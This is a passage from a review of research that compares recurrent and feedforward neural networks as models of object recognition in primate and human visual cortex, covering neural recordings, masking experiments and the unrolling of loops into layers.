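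With fixed weights, most of the recurrent networks predicted the early response as well as the six-layer feedforward network did, and they predicted the late response better. But a feedforward network's output stops shortly after the picture disappears, while the neurons keep responding. When Nayebi and colleagues kept the picture on for the feedforward network, it predicted the late response slightly better than the best recurrent networks did, though it predicted the early response less well than before. At least part of the recurrent networks' advantage on the late response therefore comes from their output lasting longer after the picture disappears.

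A response can last without units exchanging signals. Nayebi and colleagues built a network in which each unit's activity faded at a rate learned in training. It predicted late responses in V4 and posterior IT less well than almost all the networks with connections between units, so those connections seem to do more than prolong the response. Nayebi and colleagues report this advantage only for V4 and posterior IT, not for the parts of IT further forward.

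Refitting the weights for each time bin largely removed the difference between recurrent and feedforward networks. Predictions became worse from the 130–140 ms bin to the 200–210 ms bin for networks of every depth tested, including one with 152 layers, and by a similar amount for the best recurrent network.

This weakens one argument for recurrence in IT. AlexNet's score fell sharply over time in the study by Kar and colleagues, but if that was because AlexNet lacks recurrence, the score of a network with suitable loops should have fallen less. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that late responses may include activity that is peculiar to each animal and has little to do with recognising objects. In support, they found that their six-layer feedforward network predicted one monkey's IT responses about as well as another monkey's IT neurons did, both early and late, though they caution that this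 comparison needs data from more monkeys. The later object solution times for challenge images still need an explanation, because Kar and colleagues measured them from IT activity, not from how well a network predicted it.

### Matching object solution times

Networks can also be compared with IT by the order in which they solve images. Kubilius and colleagues assigned the first pass of CORnet-S's IT stage to the first 150 ms after the image appeared, and the second pass to later times. They then tested whether CORnet-S and IT solved the same images late. The correlation was 0.25, which is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance. With only two passes, the network could do little more than divide the images roughly into early and late.

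Kubilius and colleagues gave feedforward networks a score of 0 on this test, since a single response has no timing. That score counted toward Brain-Score, the average of four scores for predicting V4 responses, IT responses, human choices and solution times. CORnet-S had the highest Brain-Score of the networks they tested, at 0.471. Its three scores other than timing must average about 0.54, and a feedforward network with the same three scores would get only 0.41 overall. The researchers report that CORnet-S was still one of the top models without the timing score, which is a weaker result than a clear lead.

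Nayebi and colleagues gave feedforward networks a fairer test by treating successive layers as successive moments between 70 and 260 ms, so an image that only a late layer can solve has a late solution time. Even the 152-layer network matched the order of IT's solution times less well than the best recurrent networks did. The network with fading units improved little, if at all, on its feedforward counterpart. This is some of the best evidence that loops contribute something beyond extra processing steps, because the deepest feedforward networks already had many steps.

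However, this result depends on using each network's features unchanged. In another analysis, Nayebi and colleagues first used regression to map each layer to IT's activity, with separate weights for each moment, and then calculated solution times on different images. Relatively shallow feedforward networks did about as well as the recurrent ones. Their features contained enough information to reproduce IT's timing once the regression supplied the changes over time, but the networks could not produce those changes themselves.

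Refitting the regression at each moment is a reasonable way to find out what information a network contains. But a test of whether a network works like the brain should keep the regression weights fixed over time, because otherwise some of the match to brain responses may come from the regression instead of the network.

### Networks trained on human brain activity

Kietzmann and colleagues trained their networks to reproduce changes in human brain activity over time. They used MEG recordings from 15 people who viewed 92 pictures of objects, faces and bodies for 500 ms each while watching for a paper clip. From these recordings they estimated activity in V1 to V3, in a set of intermediate areas, and in a set of high-level areas that includes the human counterpart of IT. For each set of areas, they computed how dissimilar the responses to different pictures were at every moment, to track how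 the grouping of the pictures changed.

A distinction between animate and inanimate things peaked in the high-level areas at about 160 ms and vanished there by about 200 ms. It then peaked in the intermediate areas at about 260 ms, while returning more weakly in the high-level ones, so the changes did not simply move up the hierarchy.

Kietzmann and colleagues also ran a test, like the one Anthes and colleagues used for V4 and IT, of whether earlier tables from one group of areas helped to predict later tables from another. They found a forward effect from about 70 ms. The feedback effect peaked just after 110 ms from intermediate to early areas, and at about 140 and 260 ms from high-level to intermediate areas. This supports feedback during the first 300 ms, although the analysis is again correlational.

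The networks had six layers, some of which had to reproduce the tables from particular brain areas. Kietzmann and colleagues trained them on 141,000 other photographs from the same categories and also trained them to classify objects. They then tested the networks on the original 92 pictures, using recordings held back from training.

Kietzmann and colleagues let each unit in their feedforward networks keep a fraction of its previous activity, so that its response could change over time. If the input is always 1 and the fraction is 0.5, the unit's activity goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2. These "ramping" networks also had larger filters, to make up for the parameters that lateral and top-down connections add to the recurrent network. The two ramping networks had 3.0 and 4.3 million parameters, and the recurrent network had 4.0 million.

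The table shows how well each type of network followed the average dissimilarity between pictures over time, as a correlation with the held-back recordings.

| Areas | Ramping feedforward networks | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| V1 to V3 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| High-level | 0.47 | 0.97 |

A network could produce these correlations even if it grouped the wrong pictures together, because the average could still rise and fall at the right times. But the recurrent networks also did better when Kietzmann and colleagues compared the full tables moment by moment, and when they used the networks to predict fMRI data from the same people.

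They then silenced a growing share of the lateral or top-down connections in the trained recurrent networks, a method they called virtual cooling. Both types of connection contributed to the match with the brain, although the match with high-level areas depended less on top-down connections.

The comparison controls well for the number of parameters and for slow responses, but not for depth. In the recurrent network, a signal can go through many rounds of filtering before it affects a late response, but in the ramping networks it goes through six at most. AlexNet and the 16-layer network VGG16 also did worse than the recurrent networks, but Kietzmann and colleagues had not trained them on the recordings. A deeper feedforward network trained on the recordings might have done better. The paper's title states that recurrence is required, but the results show only that a six-layer feedforward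 network with ramping units is not enough.

### Average responses in V1 and V2

Feedforward networks are at an obvious disadvantage when the task is to predict change over time. Zhang, Rockwell and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction*, removed this disadvantage by having networks predict only the average firing rates of monkey neurons in V1 and V2. For each of three sets of recordings, they compared at least 288 feedforward networks with recurrent versions that had only lateral loops and the same settings and number of parameters. Each feedforward network had 24 recurrent versions, which differed in how many steps they ran and how they combined the results of those steps.

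| Neurons | Pictures | Time on screen | Gain from recurrence, all data | Gain with a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 in V1 | 7,250, close to the size of the neuron's own patch | 60 ms | Small | Not given |
| 79 in V1 and V2 | 8,000, 8 degrees wide | 47 ms | 2% | 6.5% |
| 34 in V1 and V2 | 2,250, 10 degrees wide | 500 ms | 5% | 11% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gains to contextual modulation, which should be strongest when a picture is large and shown for a long time. But the third set also had far fewer pictures, and recurrence helped more when there was less training data. At 2,000 pictures, which is a quarter of the second set and about the size of the whole third set, the gain was 6.5% for pictures shown briefly and 5% for those shown for a long time. The amount of data may therefore explain much of the difference between these two sets.

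Zhang and colleagues also approximated their recurrent networks by summing feedforward chains of different lengths that shared filters. Across settings, the performance of the two versions correlated at 0.88. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks may predict better partly because they combine many solutions, which often works better than relying on one. If so, recurrence would help prediction even if the neurons' responses did not depend on loops.

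One version of the recurrent network also showed some signs of resembling V1 more closely. Its units produced an initial burst of activity that settled to a lower level, and they responded less to bars or striped patterns that extended beyond their preferred size. V1 neurons do the same, and the network showed these effects even though Zhang and colleagues had trained it only on average responses. These effects are simpler than the figure-ground signal in Lamme's experiments, and a network could reproduce them without organising a scene into objects.

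### What the early comparisons controlled for

| Study | Training task | Parameters | Depth | Fit over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayebi and colleagues, 2018 and 2021 | Object labels | Matched in the tests of accuracy | Feedforward networks with up to 152 layers | Fixed weights, and refitted in a separate analysis |
| Kubilius and colleagues | Object labels | Not matched | Many published networks, trained in different ways | Average responses and solution times |
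| Kietzmann and colleagues | MEG recordings and object labels | Approximately matched | Not matched | Direct comparison of dissimilarities |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average firing rates | Matched | Two feedforward layers for each recurrent layer | Average responses only |

A stricter test would train recurrent and feedforward networks with equal numbers of processing steps on the same task, then compare both with the brain using one fixed set of weights. It would also control for the number of parameters, since larger networks may do better whether or not they are recurrent. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025), a behavioural study, found that size was more closely linked to accuracy than recurrence was.

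### Later tests on people

In *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components*, Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) used the same MEG recordings to test two networks trained only on object labels. CORnet-Z is feedforward, and CORnet-R has loops within each area but no feedback between areas. They combined the features of both networks and compared them, as predictors of the brain responses, with 229 descriptions that people had given the pictures, such as "furry", "ear" and "dog". They refitted the weights at every time point, so both sets of predictors had a good chance of matching the responses as they changed.

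From 66 to 128 ms, the network features explained activity in V1 to V3 better than the descriptions did. In the high-level areas, the descriptions explained activity better from 146 ms, and the network features explained nothing that the descriptions did not. The descriptions show that late activity carries information about parts and categories that these networks failed to capture, with or without loops. They are not an alternative theory of how vision works, since people had to recognise the pictures to provide them.

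The recurrent networks that succeeded in 2019 had feedback between layers and had learned from MEG recordings, and either difference could explain why this result was not the same. The combined analysis also does not isolate what CORnet-R contributed beyond CORnet-Z. It therefore shows that local loops and training on object labels were not enough, but the loops may still have helped.

Networks can also be used to identify what recurrent processing changes in the brain. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* describes an experiment that combined backward masking with EEG and fMRI in people. The effects attributed to recurrence began at about 100 ms in early visual cortex and appeared at around 175 and 300 ms in lateral occipital cortex, an area involved in object recognition. Comparisons with convolutional networks indicated that recurrence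 shifted the features there from mainly mid-level towards higher-level ones.

If the masks removed recurrent processing without weakening the forward response, the result supports Kar and colleagues' suggestion that deep networks use extra layers to do what the brain does through recurrence. A good match between a late layer and the brain's response would then be weak evidence that the response was feedforward.

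Researchers have also looked for signs of feedback using the error signals that travel backwards through a network during training. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) tested whether these signals in eight vision models could predict MEG and fMRI recordings from people looking at images. The error signals predicted some brain activity that the models' forward responses did not. In one model, partway through training, this included late activity and activity in later visual areas. The finding fits the idea that the brain sends error signals backwards, but the evidence is indirect. A network's error signals also depend on the image, so they could improve the prediction simply by providing additional features.

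### Moving pictures

Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (*Better, But Not Sufficient*, 2026) tested whether the advantage of recurrent networks extends to videos. They recorded from 131 IT sites while two monkeys watched 18-frame videos lasting 300 ms. They compared the responses with those of feedforward networks that processed each frame separately, recurrent networks, and networks trained on video tasks such as recognising actions or tracking objects.

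Feedforward networks predicted a significant share of the early response, at about 90–180 ms, but did much worse at about 480–570 ms. The recurrent networks did no better. Networks trained on videos made modest but reliable gains in the late period. The gains came from a subset of neurons. For these neurons, the video networks predicted late responses better than the static networks did, but predicted early responses less well.

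If these times are measured from the start of the video, the late period began 180 ms after the video ended. The networks would then have had to predict activity that continued well after the input had gone. Nayebi and colleagues had found an advantage for recurrence in this situation with still pictures. Dunnhofer and colleagues conclude that "shallow recurrence alone does not bridge the gap". Their comparison does not rule out that other forms of recurrence would help, or that recurrent networks would do better if they also learned from videos.

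The video networks' gains could come from following how an object's appearance changes or from representing its motion. To distinguish these explanations, Dunnhofer and colleagues trained decoders to tell which way an object was moving in ordinary videos. They then tested the decoders on videos that replaced the object and its surroundings with random pixels moving as the object had. These videos preserved the motion but removed shape and texture.

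On ordinary videos, decoding of direction was more accurate from the video networks than from the feedforward and recurrent networks. When decoders trained on ordinary videos were tested on random-pixel videos, accuracy fell to chance for every type of network but remained robust for the late responses of 83 IT neurons. The networks may still have contained information about the motion in a form these decoders could not use, but their code, unlike IT's, did not transfer between the two kinds of video.

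This test does not show that IT needs recurrence to represent motion. Motion signals could reach IT from V5, for example, and a model of the ventral stream alone would lack them even if its recurrent connections were correct.

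## Recognition tests with masks, occluded objects and an inactivated prefrontal area

A network may predict brain activity well without recognising objects the way people do, so accuracy, errors and response times provide a separate test of recurrent models. They can also help establish whether the brain needs recurrent processing to recognise objects. Most of the studies below try to disrupt that processing with masks, but one inactivated a prefrontal area in monkeys.

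All of these tests measure recognition, and a person can see something without recognising it. Someone who looks at a few fragments of a chair may see every fragment clearly and not know that they belong to a chair. Conversely, people can do better than chance with a masked stimulus that they deny seeing.

### Silencing ventrolateral prefrontal cortex

Kar and colleagues had found that IT took about 30 ms longer to identify the objects in challenge images, but they could not tell which circuit caused the delay. One candidate was ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the lower side of the frontal lobe that exchanges signals with IT. In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex...*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) tested it by injecting parts of the area with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, while recording from IT. The monkeys viewed an image of an object,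 such as an apple, a car or a dog, and then chose which of two objects they had seen (Gold, 2020, *Neural pathway crucial to successful rapid object recognition in primates*).

When the prefrontal area was partly silenced, IT activity carried poorer information about the object from about 150 ms after the image appeared. The monkeys also made more errors on images for which this information normally emerges late in IT, and the increase in errors matched the loss of information. The effects were smaller for images for which it emerges early. Both the monkeys' choices and their IT activity became more like those of feedforward networks.

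This is stronger evidence for recurrence than a delay is, because Kar and DiCarlo changed the circuit and observed the effect. A general loss of attention or motivation might also impair performance most on difficult images, but it would not easily explain why IT's late activity in particular got worse. The experiment is less informative about how the prefrontal area helps. Muscimol acts for much longer than the monkey looks at any one image, so IT might need a rapid signal in response to each image or only a steady background signal. The signals might also reach IT through another area.

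Wehrheim and Kar (2026), in *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout of the Ventral Stream...*, looked for signals that depend on the image. They recorded from 437 neurons in IT and 234 in ventrolateral prefrontal cortex while two monkeys did a recognition task with 1,320 images. Prefrontal activity matched the monkeys' choices no better than IT activity did. It should have matched them better if the prefrontal area only read out IT activity to make a choice. Prefrontal activity explained about 10% of IT's responses, and markedly more for images whose object identity became decodable from IT late. When they removed the part of IT activity that they could predict from prefrontal activity, object identity became harder to decode from IT, especially for those images.

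That last result does not show which way the information travelled. If prefrontal neurons copied IT's object signal, their activity would predict that signal, and removing it would also make decoding worse. The silencing experiment is better evidence that IT depends on the prefrontal area, and the recordings suggest that the prefrontal contribution varies with the image. Together they make a good case for a loop between IT and the prefrontal area.

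But this loop reaches beyond the visual areas, so researchers cannot treat IT's late activity as a pure sign of the local recurrence that Lamme considers sufficient for seeing. The result also does not favour theories that tie consciousness to the frontal lobes, because it concerns recognition, not experience. It is also unclear whether IT needs the prefrontal area's help during passive viewing, since Kar and DiCarlo silenced that area during a task, while the earlier recordings found late solutions even when monkeys had no task.

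### Recognising objects from fragments

Researchers have mostly studied recurrence in people by hiding part of an object. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed 21 people fragments of 325 objects for 25 to 150 ms, followed by a grey screen or a noise pattern. The participants said whether each object was an animal, a chair, a face, a fruit or a vehicle, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

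Without the mask, people chose correctly 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% when only about 10% was. The mask impaired recognition of whole objects only at the shortest exposures, but it severely impaired recognition of fragments at exposures of up to 100 ms. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern with unfamiliar shapes, so people do not need to have seen partly hidden versions of a particular object before to recognize it from fragments.

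Tang and colleagues then compared the effect of the mask with the timing of brain responses. In an earlier experiment, they had recorded from electrodes inside the brains of patients with epilepsy. Fragments evoked later responses than whole objects did, and the delay varied with which parts of the object were visible. At one electrode, the response peaked at 206 ms for one set of fragments and at 248 ms for another set from the same object. They showed 650 of these images with masks to 33 other people. Among images of the kinds of object to which an electrode responded most, masks impaired recognition more for those that had evoked later responses.

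The correlation was 0.37, so response time accounted for about 14% of the variation in the effect of the mask. The relationship is weak, although the measurements came from different people and each response time came from a single trial. It suggests that the effect of the mask and longer response times partly reflect the same extra processing, but it doesn't show that the processing is recurrent.

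Tang and colleagues next gave the images to AlexNet. They trained a classifier on its features for whole objects and tested the classifier on fragments of other objects. It did better than chance but worse than people when less than 40% of the object was visible. Several deeper feedforward networks, including the 50-layer ResNet50, also did worse than people.

To add recurrence, the researchers connected all 4,096 units in a late layer of AlexNet to one another in a Hopfield network. The connections in such a network store certain patterns of activity. Starting from an incomplete pattern, the network repeatedly applies the rule

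h(t) = f(W h(t − 1))

where h(t) is the list of unit activities at step t, W holds the connection weights and f limits every activity to between −1 and 1. Take a toy network of three units that stores the pattern (1, 1, −1), with each weight equal to the product of the two stored values it connects and no unit connected to itself. If it starts at (1, −1, −1), with the middle value wrong, it moves to (0, 1, 0), then to (1, 0, −1), and then to (1, 1, −1), where it stays.

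Tang and colleagues' network stored AlexNet's response to each whole object. When they started the network from the response to a few fragments, its activity moved towards the responses to whole objects of the right category. It classified 57% of the partial objects correctly, significantly more than with AlexNet's features alone. Its pattern of successes across objects also became more like people's as it ran. The researchers imitated masking by switching the input to a noise pattern partway through. The network got 58% right when they did this after 256 steps, compared with 37% after two steps.

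The comparison with AlexNet is not quite fair. The Hopfield network stored a pattern for every whole object, apparently including those it then had to recognise from fragments, whereas the classifier on AlexNet's features had to generalise to new objects. Tang and colleagues also retrained AlexNet on the 325 whole objects, but this didn't improve its recognition when little of an object was visible, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference. The model is good evidence that a loop can complete a pattern, but the brain may do so in another way. Tang and colleagues accept that some feedforward network might recognise the fragments too.

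### Timing under occlusion

*Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (2026) puts the usual delay for occluded objects at 50–100 ms. Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, measured this delay with MEG in 15 people. They showed a camel, a deer, a car or a motorcycle for 34 ms, with black circles covering 0%, 60% or 80% of the object. On half the trials, a changing mask began 17 ms after the picture disappeared and lasted for 102 ms. The researchers trained classifiers on the MEG signals at each time point to distinguish between pairs of objects.

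| Object | First reliable decoding | Peak | Effect of the mask on decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 79 ms | 139 ms | No significant effect |
| 60% covered | 123 ms | 199 ms | No reliable decoding at any time |

At 80% occlusion, decoding failed even without a mask, although people still named the objects better than chance. In a separate test with 16 people, the mask reduced accuracy for covered objects but not for fully visible ones.

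A weaker signal takes longer to rise above the noise, so the later onset could reflect a weak response instead of a slow one. Rajaei and colleagues checked this by training classifiers on fully visible objects and testing them on covered objects, and vice versa. If the signals differed only in strength, training on the stronger signal should have worked better. But the best match between the two conditions was shifted in time, which supports a real delay in processing.

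Rajaei and colleagues also tested how well a classifier trained at one moment worked at others. With covered objects, the classifiers worked over a wide range of times around 200 ms, mostly over the same sensors at the back and side of the head. They took this as a sign of sustained local recurrence, not feedback from prefrontal cortex, which they expected to arrive later. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014) similarly argues that local feedback helps recognition while it is under way, before slower frontal and parietal signals arrive.

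This seems to conflict with the prefrontal results in monkeys, where inactivation impaired IT's activity from about 150 ms onwards. The difference might come from the pictures, since Rajaei and colleagues allow that more distant feedback could contribute when objects appear on natural backgrounds. The evidence for local recurrence is also indirect, because a pattern's persistence over time is not enough to identify the connections that maintain it.

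The model that Rajaei and colleagues call a hierarchical recurrent ResNet is a standard 152-layer feedforward network, which they describe as five layers with loops. Its layers have different weights, whereas a true loop would use the same weights on each pass. The network recognised occluded objects as well as people did, and much better than AlexNet. At 60% occlusion, it predicted the brain responses at 151–300 ms better than AlexNet did, while the two networks did about equally well at 80–150 ms.

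These results show an advantage of depth. Rajaei and colleagues attribute the network's success to the number of nonlinear operations it performs. It needed 13 of its "recurrent" stages to match people at 60% occlusion and 43 at 80%, so more difficult images required more processing steps. This fits a brain that runs a loop for longer on difficult images, but the network performed the additional steps with extra layers.

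None of the networks that Tang and colleagues tested matched people, not even the deep ones. One likely reason is that they trained the final classifier only on whole objects. Rajaei and colleagues trained theirs on two levels of occlusion and tested it on the third, so it had usually learned from some occluded objects. It could therefore learn which of the network's features survive when part of an object is missing. A feedforward network's performance under occlusion thus depends partly on what its classifier was trained on.

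### Very rapid streams of pictures

Covering part of an object removes information as well as making the object harder to process. Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes...*, kept the objects whole and shortened the time available to process them. Seventeen people viewed streams of 11 pictures, each on screen for 17 or 34 ms, and said whether each stream had included a face. Only the middle picture could be a face, and the pictures before and after it masked it.

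People still did well, with a d′ of 1.95 at 17 ms per picture (about 84% hits and 16% false alarms if they had no bias) and 3.58 at 34 ms. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues used MEG to find when brain activity best distinguished individual pictures and when it best distinguished faces from objects. They also compared the MEG patterns with fMRI patterns from early visual cortex and IT to estimate when each area represented the picture most strongly. As a control, they showed the same pictures alone for 500 ms.

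| Time on screen | Individual pictures, peak | Faces against objects, peak | Early visual cortex, peak | IT, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms, shown alone | 121 ms | 136 ms | 104 ms | 131 ms |
| 34 ms, in a stream | 100 ms | 169 ms | 87 ms and 169 ms | 166 ms |
| 17 ms, in a stream | 96 ms | 197 ms | 80 ms and 202 ms (the second not significant) | 195 ms |

When the pictures were shown faster, the first wave of activity peaked earlier, but information about category peaked later. If the first wave carried a picture's category straight up the visual areas, both peaks should have shifted in the same direction. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues conclude that the next pictures cut off the first wave, and that the brain made up for this with longer recurrent processing.

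They interpret the second peak in early visual cortex as feedback from IT. But in the 34 ms streams, the second peak came only 3 ms after the peak in IT, less than the roughly 10 ms a signal takes to cross a single stage in monkeys. Feedback could still explain the second peak, because it could start before activity in IT peaks. Alternatively, a third area might have driven both peaks, or activity in IT might have leaked into the MEG estimate for early visual cortex, since MEG locates activity only roughly.

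Mohsenzadeh and colleagues also argue that recurrence had an influence from the start, because decoding began at different times in the three conditions. This argument is less convincing, because they put the start of decoding in the 500 ms condition at 28 ms, well before signals normally reach human V1, and weaker signals tend to become detectable later anyway.

The streams could help to test recurrent processing theory, but this experiment did not test it. People usually detected the face, and Mohsenzadeh and colleagues did not compare the feedback signal between trials where people saw the face and trials where they didn't. They suggest that future studies use stronger masks to find out whether the signal disappears when people can no longer see the face.

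### Masked brain responses and networks of different depth

In *A critical test of deep convolutional neural networks' ability to capture recurrent processing...*, Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2022) combined masking with a comparison of networks. They recorded EEG while 62 people sorted pictures into five categories, and analysed data from 59 of the people. The pictures showed 120 objects, each on a plain background and on three backgrounds of increasing complexity. On half the trials, a 500 ms mask followed the picture.

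Loke and colleagues used feedforward ResNets with 4, 6, 10, 18 or 34 layers and treated greater depth as a stand-in for more recurrence. They trained ten copies of each from different random starting weights.

Without a mask, people were almost always right whatever the background, and so was the 34-layer network. A mask made people less accurate on complex backgrounds, where the 10-layer network also did worse. Loke and colleagues therefore describe masking as making a person perform like a shallower network. The comparison fits the results well, but a person and a network can lose accuracy on the same pictures for different reasons.

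The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the dissimilarity tables from each network's layers to the table from the EEG responses. On unmasked trials, networks with 10 or more layers explained the responses at 90–250 ms better than those with 4 or 6. Every network explained unmasked responses better than masked ones. This difference began at about 98 ms for the 18-layer network and peaked at about 200 ms, when it was larger for the deeper networks.

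Loke and colleagues conclude that the deeper networks capture some recurrent processing. They had predicted that depth would make no difference on masked trials, because the mask would have removed the recurrence, but the deeper networks did better than shallower ones on those trials too, at about 90–122 ms and 174–237 ms. Either the mask left some recurrence intact or depth helps for reasons unrelated to recurrence. The mask also evokes its own brain activity, which makes the response to the picture harder for any model to predict. This could explain why even the 4-layer network did worse on masked trials.

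The researchers also infer that activity before 98 ms is purely feedforward, because neither masking nor depth had an effect by then. But the mask's signals take more than 50 ms to reach V1, so a mask cannot interrupt any recurrence before then. All the networks scored far below the maximum that noise in the data would allow, and Loke and colleagues suggest that models need other kinds of recurrence, such as feedback that inhibits or multiplies activity.

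### Size against recurrence

Unlike these studies, the one by Maniquet and colleagues compared people with both recurrent networks and deeper feedforward networks of similar size. It used 15 networks and data from 218 people. Nine of the networks were recurrent, with lateral connections, top-down connections or both. The other six were feedforward, including two that the researchers made deeper so that they had about as many parameters as a recurrent network of the same family. The networks ranged from about 4.5 million to 110 million parameters.

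People saw an object from one of eight categories, such as a cat, a bus or a banana, for 50 ms, with a mask on half the trials. In one condition the object appeared on plain grey. In 16 others, the researchers added a cluttered background, covered or deleted 40% or 80% of the object, or scrambled its coarse or fine detail. The mask reduced accuracy in the eight hardest conditions but had no significant effect in the rest. People also responded more slowly in the conditions where the mask reduced accuracy more (correlation 0.92). By the usual standards, then, the pictures needed recurrent processing, so the recurrent networks should have had an advantage.

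The networks' accuracy rose with their number of parameters, with a correlation of 0.69, and once Maniquet and colleagues controlled for size, recurrence had no significant effect. The relationship with size was stronger in the hard conditions (0.75) than in the easy ones (0.55). The largest network, the feedforward VGG16, was about 10% more accurate than the others on average. Its pattern of accuracy across conditions was also the closest to people's, with a correlation of 0.85. Lateral and top-down connections did not each help with a different kind of picture, although the researchers had expected this from the connections' roles in the brain.

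The result depends on how one measures size. Maniquet and colleagues acknowledge that if they had counted units instead of parameters, recurrence would have improved performance without increasing size. That would fit the proposal by Nayebi and colleagues that recurrence reduces the number of neurons needed.

The result also depends on which feedforward networks serve as controls. In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Spoerer and colleagues introduced one of the families of network that Maniquet and colleagues used, and found that recurrent networks recognised partly covered digits better than feedforward networks with about as many parameters. Those feedforward networks had larger filters or more of them, but no additional layers. When Maniquet and colleagues added layers, the recurrent networks' advantage disappeared. Both results make sense if recognition improves with the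 number of successive operations, which loops and layers both increase.

### Errors and reaction times

Two networks can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Maniquet and colleagues therefore counted how often people and networks mistook each category for each of the others, and correlated the two sets of counts. The table gives the average correlations and the correlation between two halves of the human data.

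| Comparison with people | Masked trials | Unmasked trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Feedforward networks | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Other people | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The larger recurrent networks matched human confusions less well, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and match, while the feedforward networks showed no such decline. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that recurrence makes networks more human-like, because greater size had otherwise brought the networks closer to people.

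The decline appears across only nine recurrent networks from two families, and the larger ones generally had more recurrent connections, so it could come from size, from recurrence or from the way these designs combine signals. The gap between recurrent and feedforward networks was also smaller on unmasked trials, as one would expect if the mask had removed some of the recurrent processing in people. But this is only a difference between averages, and the recurrent networks had no advantage even on unmasked trials.

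Reaction times support recurrence more strongly. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy in biological vision*, Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) let a recurrent network process a photograph until its confidence in an answer passed a threshold, and they used the number of steps as its reaction time. These times predicted human reaction times to the same photographs better than feedforward networks did, including some with as many parameters.

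Later work supports the link with speed. *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2023) measured how uncertain a recurrent network remained as it ran. This measure tracked human reaction times in four kinds of task, including grouping parts of a picture and categorising scenes. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* (2023) compared networks with people who watched rapid streams of pictures. Only networks that combined successive pictures through lateral connections matched how people performed. This study measured choices, so the behavioural evidence for recurrence extends beyond reaction times.

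The two sets of findings can both be true because reaction times depend on how much processing a picture needs before the answer is clear, while confusions depend on which features the system relies on when it gets the answer wrong. For example, a person and a recurrent network might both take longer to respond to a half-hidden cat than to a fully visible one, but the person might mistake it for a bird because of its outline, and the network might mistake it for a banana because of its texture.

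Maniquet and colleagues gave every recurrent network five steps and compared only one answer per picture with people's choices, whereas Spoerer and colleagues let the network stop early on easy pictures and continue on hard ones. Fixing the number of steps removes much of what distinguishes a recurrent network from a feedforward one, and Maniquet and colleagues note that the choice of step can change a recurrent network's accuracy considerably. A fairer comparison with human errors would let each network stop when it was confident, then compare its mistakes and reaction times with those of the same people on the same pictures.

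## Rewriting a recurrent network as a feedforward one

In several of the comparisons above, a feedforward network with enough layers did about as well as a network with loops. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be turned into a feedforward network that gives the same output, by making a copy of the recurrent network for each step. Researchers call this unrolling or unfolding, and some have used it to argue that theories like Lamme's are either false or untestable.

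### An example with one unit

Consider a single unit that adds half of its own previous output to its input x:

h(t) = max(0, x + 0.5·h(t − 1))

Its output starts at h(0) = 0. If x = 1, the first step gives 1, the second gives 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the third gives 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75.

To remove the loop, replace the unit with three units in a row, one for each step:

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, x + 0.5a)
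- c = max(0, x + 0.5b)

With x = 1, these give 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so c ends with the same output as the recurrent unit. The two outputs match for every other value of x.

The chain needs x at every layer, because the recurrent unit receives x at every step. If only the first unit received it, the outputs would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The two connections in the chain must also have the same weight, 0.5, since both replace the same loop.

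### Conditions and costs

The chain matches the recurrent unit for only three steps. At the fourth step, the recurrent unit reaches 1.875, while the chain stays at 1.75 unless someone adds a fourth unit. So the builder has to decide in advance how many steps to reproduce.

Unrolling a larger network requires a copy of every unit and connection for each step. A network of 1,000 units that runs for 30 steps becomes one of 30,000 units. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte ask whether the unrolled network is realistic, which for neuroscience means that it would fit in the animal's brain and need no more processing steps than the animal can manage. Only some recurrent networks pass this test after unrolling. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte regard feedforward networks as a special case of recurrent ones, because any recurrent network becomes feedforward when the weights of its loops are set to zero.

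A network that follows a changing scene is harder to rewrite as a feedforward one. Such a network can combine each new image with a prediction based on everything before it. An exact feedforward version would need another set of layers for each new moment, so any version of finite size has a limited memory. The feedforward version also can't use fewer steps on easy pictures than on hard ones, as a recurrent network can.

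Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that the brain uses recurrence largely because a loop reuses the same connections, so it needs fewer neurons and connections than the equivalent feedforward network. Neurons and their connections take up space and use energy, and an animal has to learn the strength of each connection from limited experience or inherit it through a genome of limited size.

Recurrence saves resources only if repeating the same operation is useful, as it is in tracing contours. There are too many possible contours for the brain to have a neuron for each, but a simple local rule covers most of them: neighbouring edges that nearly line up probably belong together. Applying the rule once joins the clearest pairs, and applying it again uses those pairs to settle the doubtful ones. This resembles the incremental grouping that Lamme associates with seeing, but efficiency would explain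 the recurrence equally well if recurrence had nothing to do with experience.

Besides efficiency, they cite goals and expectations, which feedback has to carry in because they depend partly on areas outside the visual system. For example, someone who rings the bell at their mother's house expects to see her at the door. But if the feedback only makes some features easier to detect, one sweep down and one sweep up are enough, and such a system is easy to unroll.

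### Residual networks as unrolled loops

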